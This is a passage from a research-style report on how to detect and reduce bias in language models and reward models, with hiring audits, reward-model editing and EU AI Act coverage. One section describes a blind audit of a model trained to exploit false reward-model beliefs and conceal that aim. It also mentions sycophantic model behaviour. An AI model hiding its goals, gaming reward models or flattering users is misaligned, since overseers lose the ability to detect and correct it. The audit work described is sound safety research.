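where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. When GPT-4 put "black" or "white" after eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it gave every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for a score of 1. Yet on a standard direct test, where the right answer is that the question does not give enough information, GPT-4 was correct 98 per cent of the time.

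The eight models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. Sorting words may only show that a model has learned that a stereotype exists, as any good model of English must, so Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended which of two jobs each should apply for. It was more likely to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate and the executive job for the white one. Both jobs had to go to somebody, so neither recommendation looked discriminatory by itself.

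Models from at least some companies show less bias on the word test when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compares test results with and without reasoning for 15 stereotypes.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
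| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison used two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. Reasoning evidently does not weaken associations in general, because it had no such effect on those unrelated to social groups, such as the negative flavour of the word "cause", which often appears next to words like "damage". The models may have recognised a sensitive topic and answered as their safety training had taught them. If so, associations about social groups may still affect decisions where the topic is harder to recognise.

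### Paired inputs

Hiring is a good place to look for such decisions, because an auditor can send a model two applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Most pairs got the same answer twice, so the result depends on the rest. GPT-3.5, from 2023, said yes to only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is

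(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of white applicants, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among large American employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected a bias from the pretraining text and then became more accurate. That is plausible, but they didn't compare any base model with its finished version, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

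A model that shows no bias in a simple test may still be biased in a real hiring system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used short prompts with instructions not to discriminate. They then added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The bias disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all settings, gaps in interview rates by race or sex reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

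Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the praise for diversity on Meta's page caused the bias. When they removed those phrases, the bias remained about as large. In open models, they could also examine the network's internal activity. They found a direction in this activity that separated Black from white names and moved every candidate to the midpoint. If white names averaged 3 along this direction and Black names 1, every candidate would get 2. This reduced the bias to less than 2.5 points in every setting. It also reduced a preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using names and other direct statements of race. The models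 had therefore probably inferred race from the college. This locates the bias within the network, but it doesn't show which stage of training put it there.

Paired audits also require somebody to choose what to vary. Tools such as the one in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) write the résumés automatically, changing one characteristic at a time, but they work from a list of protected groups. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice as well. A language model read 30 applications, suggested attributes that might affect the decision, and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The more attributes it suggested, the stronger the evidence each one needed. With 50 attributes, for instance, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would become 0.05/50 = 0.001.

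In one test, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

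The search also found preferences that earlier audits had not looked for, such as one for Spanish speakers in hiring. That preference may be reasonable if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers, and Arcuschin and colleagues say they use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not. A third of the detected biases are uncertain because their 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero. But the researchers also excluded many significant effects of race and gender because models had mentioned the attribute in more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions, even if only to dismiss it. Stated reasoning therefore reveals some biases, though not the ones Karvonen and Marks found.

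How an auditor signals the user's identity can also change the result. Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to continue passages on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the user made the request in African American English. An audit that used only one of these signals would misrepresent how the models treat Black users.

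### Altered answers and reward models

An auditor can examine a reward model by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest which features to change. The language model reads two scored answers and proposes an explanation for the difference in their scores, such as more confident wording. Another model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

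In one example, a user asks how accurate a system will be after an update expected to bring it to about 70 per cent. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The altered answer replaces "can" with "should", which sounds firmer but adds no information. Suppose a reward model scores the plain answer at 1.0 and the firmer one at 1.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.3 difference gives a predicted 57 per cent chance that a rater would choose the firmer answer.

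For one reward model, explanations from the best version of the tool passed both checks 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for explanations from GPT-4o. Yet that version's explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred 92 per cent of the time. Evidently, an explanation can describe a feature that usually accompanies a high score but that the reward model does not respond to. An auditor who skipped the rewriting step would get many convincing but wrong explanations.

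From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six stylistic habits that another reward model seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, formal wording and repeating the user's own details. The method can only explain differences between the answers it receives, so it won't detect a bias against a dialect if every answer is in standard English.

Auditors with access to a reward model's internals can also look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes patterns for mathematical reasoning and for ethical considerations, and sorts them by whether they are associated with answers people prefer. There are too many patterns for people to examine, so GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. Any errors in its descriptions will carry over into the audit.

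### Unplanned patterns in preference data

Developers can also look for bias in the ratings before they train a reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns as rules that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains a list. A program then measures how strongly each pattern goes with a label. If 20 of 100 preferred answers contain a list and only 5 of 100 rejected ones do, the odds ratio is

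(20/80)/(5/95) = 4.75.

The pattern must also hold in data that the search has not used.

The researchers tried this on RewardBench2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. In mathematics, opening like a teacher was associated with the preferred answer, and on factual questions, headings helped predict which answer was preferred. In questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up.

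A strong pattern is not necessarily a bias. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so the odds ratio of 161 may only mean that the raters chose correctly. A pattern in the data also does not show that a model will use it, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model trained on these comparisons. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they found in the training data for that task, and RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no effect on either model.

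The search can find patterns involving groups of people as well as style. In online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not, six of the ten patterns it found were words for identity groups, although nobody had specified which groups to look for. It missed "male" and "female". Both models relied on all ten patterns. The annotators may have reacted too strongly to these words, or people may write more abuse in comments about these groups. To find out which, someone would have to reread the comments or ask other annotators to label them.

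### A blind audit

In all these tests, the auditors knew roughly what kind of bias to expect. Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder test in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model also learned to exploit these supposed preferences in its answers.

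Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The fourth team could only prompt it and read the replies, which is all most outside auditors of commercial chatbots can do.

*Diff Mining* presents a newer technique that compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after training. On a model with the 52 beliefs, the words that stood out included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. The researchers knew why "chocolate" mattered because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would still need to work out what the model had learned about chocolate. Beliefs this odd may also leave clearer traces than a slight preference that thousands of raters share.

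The methods need very different kinds of access, and most detect the effect of a bias without identifying its source.

| Method | Access needed | What it can miss | What it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect and word-association tests | Prompts and replies, sometimes word probabilities | Whether the association affects real decisions | The effect |
| Paired inputs | Prompts and replies | Attributes nobody varies, and biases that need realistic context | The effect |
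| Altered answers | The reward model's scores | Features on which the sampled answers do not differ | A bias in the reward model, whether it came from raters or from earlier training |
| Pattern searches | The preference data or labels | Anything too subtle for a simple rule, such as tone or topic | A pattern in the judgements, but not the reason for it |
| Comparing a model before and after training | Both versions and their word scores | Changes that do not show up in a few telling words | The stage of training |

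### How much can auditors hope to find?

The optimistic view, which Mullainathan argued in 2019, is that hidden biases are much easier to expose in software than in people. Gao and colleagues tested each model on more than 24,000 pairs of applicants and found no significant gap in the newest OpenAI model they tested. Automated searches now find preferences that nobody had thought to test for. In the blind audit, three of the four teams uncovered a bias that the developers had tried to hide. An auditor can show that a product treats two applicants differently without knowing who the company's raters were, and that may be enough for a court or a rejected applicant.

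Sceptics can point out that GPT-4 had already passed several direct tests for bias when Bai and colleagues found its stereotyped associations, and that adding text from a company's careers page to a prompt brought back a bias that had seemed to be gone. Karvonen and Marks argue that if closely watched biases like race and gender return this easily, less familiar ones probably persist too. A developer can also correct a model's responses to the prompts in a published audit without fixing much else.

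Bias from a hidden source can probably be detected when someone can describe what triggers it as a difference between two inputs. Political slant is harder to detect because two questions about different parties can differ in more than the party.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that a bias can be traced to its source. Suppose a reward model gives lower scores to answers in African American English. Raters may have marked those answers down, or the underlying language model may already have been biased, as with the values that reward models inherit from Llama and Gemma. Either cause could produce the same scores, so testing the reward model on altered answers would not show which was responsible. The developer could train new reward models on the same ratings from several different base models. If the penalty appeared in all of them, the ratings would be a likely cause,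 though the base models might also share the bias. The developer could then check whether raters had chosen the standard English version when two answers differed only in dialect. An outsider with access only to the finished chatbot could not run either test.

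## Which design practices reduce bias from trainers and supervisors?

A developer can often reduce a bias without knowing exactly where it came from. If a reward model scores African American English too low, the same correction may work whether the model learned to do this from raters or from its pretraining text. Other practices come earlier, when the developer decides what to ask raters, or later, when people outside the team check the finished system.

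### Guidelines that ask for opinions and guidelines that set a standard

A company that wants annotators to mark hateful comments can ask whether they personally find each comment hateful, or it can give them a definition to apply, with rulings on difficult cases. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls the first kind of instruction descriptive and the second prescriptive, and advises developers to choose deliberately between them. Vague instructions produce a mixture of annotators' opinions and their guesses about what the developer wants, and nobody can separate these afterwards.

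In an experiment with social media posts, annotators who had detailed rules agreed with one another far more than annotators who gave their own views. A short definition alone brought no such improvement.

Agreement shows that annotators understood the rules, but the rules may still be wrong. For example, xAI's tutors could probably have agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer contained the word "however". Prescriptive guidelines therefore suit a developer who has a policy to enforce and is willing to take responsibility for it. Descriptive guidelines suit a developer who wants to know what people think, but the result then depends on who the annotators are and how the developer combines their views.

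The choice between applying a fixed standard and asking annotators for their opinions also determines how to handle disagreement. If two annotators disagree under a fixed standard, an annotator has made a mistake or the rules have a gap, and the developer can fix either. If the developer asked for opinions, the disagreement may reflect real differences among the public, and removing it in training would discard the information the developer wanted.

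### Training and calibrating raters

To train raters on a fixed standard, a developer usually has them all judge the same small set of items, compare their judgements with reference answers and discuss the differences. The developer can then hide items with known answers in the raters' ordinary work to check whether their standards drift.

This makes raters more alike, which is not always an improvement. Suppose each rater's score equals the right score plus a tilt t that all the raters share and a personal error with standard deviation σ. If n raters score an answer, the typical error of their average is

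√(t² + σ²/n).

If 100 raters have no shared bias and individual errors of 10 points, their average is off by about 1 point. If training cuts the individual errors to 2 points but teaches everyone the reference rater's own bias of 3 points, the raters agree much more closely, but their average is off by about 3 points.

A reference that does not depend on one person's opinion, such as the patients' pain scores in the X-ray study, avoids this problem. If no such reference exists, several people with different views can write the reference answers, although this is a weaker substitute.

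### Recording who the raters were and what they were told

Documentation lets other people look for bias, but does not remove it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes that dataset creators record details such as who collected the data and how those people were paid.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper on which features reward models score highly is a good example of reporting who the raters were and how they worked. For four of the five features tested, the researchers recruited 300 people per study through Prolific. The raters were fluent English speakers in Britain or the United States who had passed a test for AI rating work. They could declare a tie, had to explain each choice in writing, could complete no more than three tasks per study and earned about $15 an hour. These details show that no one person's habits dominated the results and that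 fatigue from rating many tasks was unlikely. They also show that the raters were experienced and fluent in English, so their preferences may differ from those of other chatbot users.

A useful record also links each rating to an anonymous rater, so that researchers can account for each rater's habits. But a record detailed enough to test for political or ethnic differences among raters contains sensitive information about them.

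### Adding altered answers that lose

Once the ratings exist, a developer can still change what a reward model learns from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring features such as jargon and vagueness for their own sake. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Label the answers in the existing comparisons for the unwanted feature.
2. Pick out the comparisons in which neither answer has it.
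3. Have a language model rewrite the losing answer so that it does.
4. Add this new comparison to the data, with the original winner still winning.
5. Mix in some ordinary comparisons and train the reward model further.

The new comparisons remove the link between the feature and winning. In the data the researchers examined, answers with jargon won 54.4 per cent of comparisons against answers without it. Adding about nine altered comparisons for every 100 of these would bring jargon's share of wins down to half, because 54.4/109 ≈ 0.5. Lists won 65.5 per cent, so they would need 31 altered comparisons per 100. Adding more than the number needed would link the feature to losing instead.

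After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 32.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 39.4 per cent. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models did about as well as before on a general test.

Disagreement between the reward models and people fell on average, but it rose for two features, from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The models had originally preferred a version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, so training against lists moved the models away from people's preferences. Before the training, the models already favoured flattery slightly less than people did. A developer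 who uses this method should therefore measure what people prefer before deciding that a feature needs correcting.

The method also requires a reward model that the developer can retrain. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models, including GPT-4o, as judges and found that the models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who uses such a judge can change its instructions but usually can't retrain it on altered pairs.

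### Editing the final layer of a reward model

Retraining takes time and new data. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave nearly all of the reward model alone and change only its last step. By that point, the model has turned an answer into a list of numbers h. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so that

score = w·h + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant.

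The method first works out how h changes with each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For this it uses simple measurements, such as word counts, and for most features also rewritten answers in which a language model has deliberately increased or reduced the feature. The result is a direction C for each feature. The new weights are

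w′ = w − λ·(w·C / C·C)·C.

The fraction measures how strongly the score depends on the feature's direction, and λ sets how much of that dependence to remove. For each feature, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a fixed amount.

For example, suppose the first number stands for length and the second for quality, with weights w = (2, 1). A long, poor answer with h = (3, 1) scores 7, and a short, good one with h = (1, 3) scores 5. The direction for length is C = (1, 0). With λ = 0.5, the weights become (1, 1) and both answers score 4. With λ = 1, the weights become (0, 1), so the good answer scores 3 and the poor one scores 1.

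For a new set of answers, the method ranks features by how much the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edits that rank highest overall. It does not require data on which answers people preferred. With about 100 examples, it made the same selection as with the full set in 89 per cent of trials.

Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on a test where the better answer has the plainer style, and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on a wider test of superficial preferences. It rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent on 1,000 real comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter answer. Liu and colleagues' own version of further training on altered pairs raised accuracy on the three tests by only 2.0, 3.5 and 4.2 points.

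The gain of 18 points on the real comparisons is hard to interpret because the test included only cases where the longer answer, with at least as much formatting, had lost. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 per cent, so the test can't distinguish a fair correction from a new bias towards brevity. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but small losses still occurred, such as one reward model's fall from 66.8 to 65.9 per cent in mathematics.

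The researchers also trained two small language models with one of the reward models, before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

| Language model | Reward model used in training | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
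| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both language models wordier and more sycophantic. Editing the reward model reversed most or all of this without reducing quality. This result may be close to the best case, because this reward model gained more from editing than any of the others on two of the three accuracy tests.

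All seven features concern style or manner. Using the method against a penalty for a dialect or a political opinion would require adding that feature to the list and finding a way to measure it. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for race inside hiring models, using names to find the direction that represents race.

### Giving suspicious choices less weight

The corrections above act on features of answers, whereas Horter and colleagues reduce the influence of individual ratings. Their method targets errors of reasoning, such as the belief that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

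An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this into a weight between 0 and 1:

c = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. The reward model then learns from the usual Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between the two scores multiplied by c, so a choice with a small c hardly changes the scores.

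Suppose three raters make the Linda mistake and one does not, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge gives each mistaken choice D = 0.8 and the correct one D = 0.2, each mistake has a weight of about 0.05 and the correct choice has a weight of about 0.95. At the start of training, the three mistakes together weigh 0.14, less than the single correct choice. If the judge's scores are closer together, at D = 0.6 and D = 0.4, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The three mistakes then total 0.81 and outweigh the correct choice.

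The judge needs to examine the rater's choice as well as the question, because a rater who knows some statistics may answer the Linda question correctly. A method that treated every rating of a difficult question as unreliable would discard the ratings that could correct the others.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small Mistral model answered 42.4 per cent of the questions correctly before training, 1.8 per cent after ordinary training on these ratings, and 67.6 per cent after training with the variable weights. With the variable weights, it still answered 53.5 per cent correctly when biased ratings outnumbered correct ones five to one. Its accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

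The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four on which it did little better than guessing, the difference was at most one point. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts, so the method needs some reliable answers from outside the ratings.

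Every question also had a right answer. The researchers left out stereotypes, which they regard as a social rather than cognitive bias. On a political question, a biased judge could treat one side's opinions as reasoning errors and quietly reduce those raters' influence. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model is used to decide that people did not mean what they chose, and defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented over many years.

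### Safeguards inside a company

Rules about who may see, test and stop a system can reduce biases that nobody has listed as features. The evidence for these rules comes from individual cases, so it can't show how much bias the rules remove on average.

If a company publishes its guidelines, people who disagree with it can look for a slant in them. It has to publish its sample answers too, because xAI's sample answers revealed more of its slant than its general principles did. But publishing rules also makes it easier to write answers that follow their wording but not their purpose.

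Companies can also have different people write the rules and test for bias, because rule writers tend to test for the faults they already had in mind. The testers also need some authority. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it.

Outside auditors are further removed from the rule writers, but what they can find depends on the access they get. In the blind audit of a model with a hidden aim, only the team limited to sending prompts failed. A company that gives auditors only the chatbot therefore offers a much weaker check.

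Complaints can reveal problems that no test covered. If William Evans had been able to raise his concerns about the St George's program with someone above his line manager, its bias might have come to light two years earlier. But complaints come only from people who notice a problem and mind it. The rejected applicants never saw their scores, and users whom a chatbot flatters have little reason to object.

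### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some checks of this kind. Most of its provisions on bias apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or admitting students, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

These provisions do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), mentions delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.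 By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

| Provision | What it covers | Does it reach trainers' judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Datasets for training, validating and testing high-risk systems | Yes, where the judgements are part of a dataset |
| Article 4a | Use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Only by permitting some checks |
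| Articles 14 and 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems in use | No |
| Article 15 | High-risk systems that keep learning after release | Only if users' or overseers' reactions become training data |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the work of trainers. Its duties apply to datasets, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires checks on annotation and labelling, design choices, and assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A company that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness, for example, would have to examine the assumption that spending reflects illness. Companies must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them.

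Article 10 does not mention raters' pay, fatigue or instructions, though a serious check of how people labelled the data would have to consider at least the instructions. It is less clear whether the article covers the scores an AI judge gives to answers during training, since those scores may never form part of a dataset. It is also unclear how far the maker of a hiring tool must investigate the ratings that another company used to train the underlying chatbot. An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the article does little about flattery or political slant.

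Testing for unfair treatment often requires information that privacy law protects, such as the records of patients' race in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act moved the permission to use such data into a new article, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers of high-risk systems may use data such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

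The new article extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, but explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias. It seems broad enough to let a developer check whether raters' politics or ethnicity affected their ratings. However, it forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make an outside audit harder.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the pre-amendment text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to enable overseers to understand a system's limitations and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who thought the AI's recommendations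 were poor still largely followed them. Authority to look beyond the AI's list, which the Danish recruiters had, appears more promising.

Articles 10 and 4a of the Act call for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into them. Deman (2026) groups these feedback loops with automation bias and emergent bias, as problems that arise in use. The Act's wording fits a hiring tool that retrains itself on recruiters' clicks, but it fits much less well when a person carries one system's errors into the training of another company's system, because no single developer sees both systems.

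### Does every correction bring in the corrector's judgement?

One objection is that none of these practices removes human judgement. Someone had to decide that jargon was a fault, choose the seven features to edit and tell the AI judge what counts as irrational. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) covers 100 papers on reducing bias. It finds that people take part in every method in some way, and calls it paradoxical that people both introduce bias and help to reduce it. Google's attempt to diversify its pictures of people produced historical errors, and the altered answers made reward models agree less with people's preferences about lists.

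The objection is stronger when a correction concentrates power. Thousands of raters have biases in many directions, some of which cancel out, but a developer who reweights the raters' choices applies a single bias to all of those choices.

The usual reply is that an open judgement which others can test is better than a hidden one. The raters never wrote down their preference for confident answers as a rule, so others had no rule to dispute. A reward model's weights record what it rewards but not why, whereas Liu and colleagues' edit specifies a named feature, a direction and an amount. Someone who thinks confidence deserves a reward can remove the confidence edit, keep the others and compare the results.

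This reply works well when there is an independent standard. Horter and colleagues could show that their judge's suspicions led to more correct answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues discovered their own mistake about lists by asking people. It works less well for contested questions. If a developer announces that it has reduced the influence of raters who oppose immigration, critics will know what it did, but no test will settle whether it was right.

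Openness also helps only people who can use what is published, and few users could inspect a correction to a reward model. A company could make its judgement easier to follow by publishing the model's scores for a fixed set of answers before and after each correction, so that anyone could see which scores rose and which fell.
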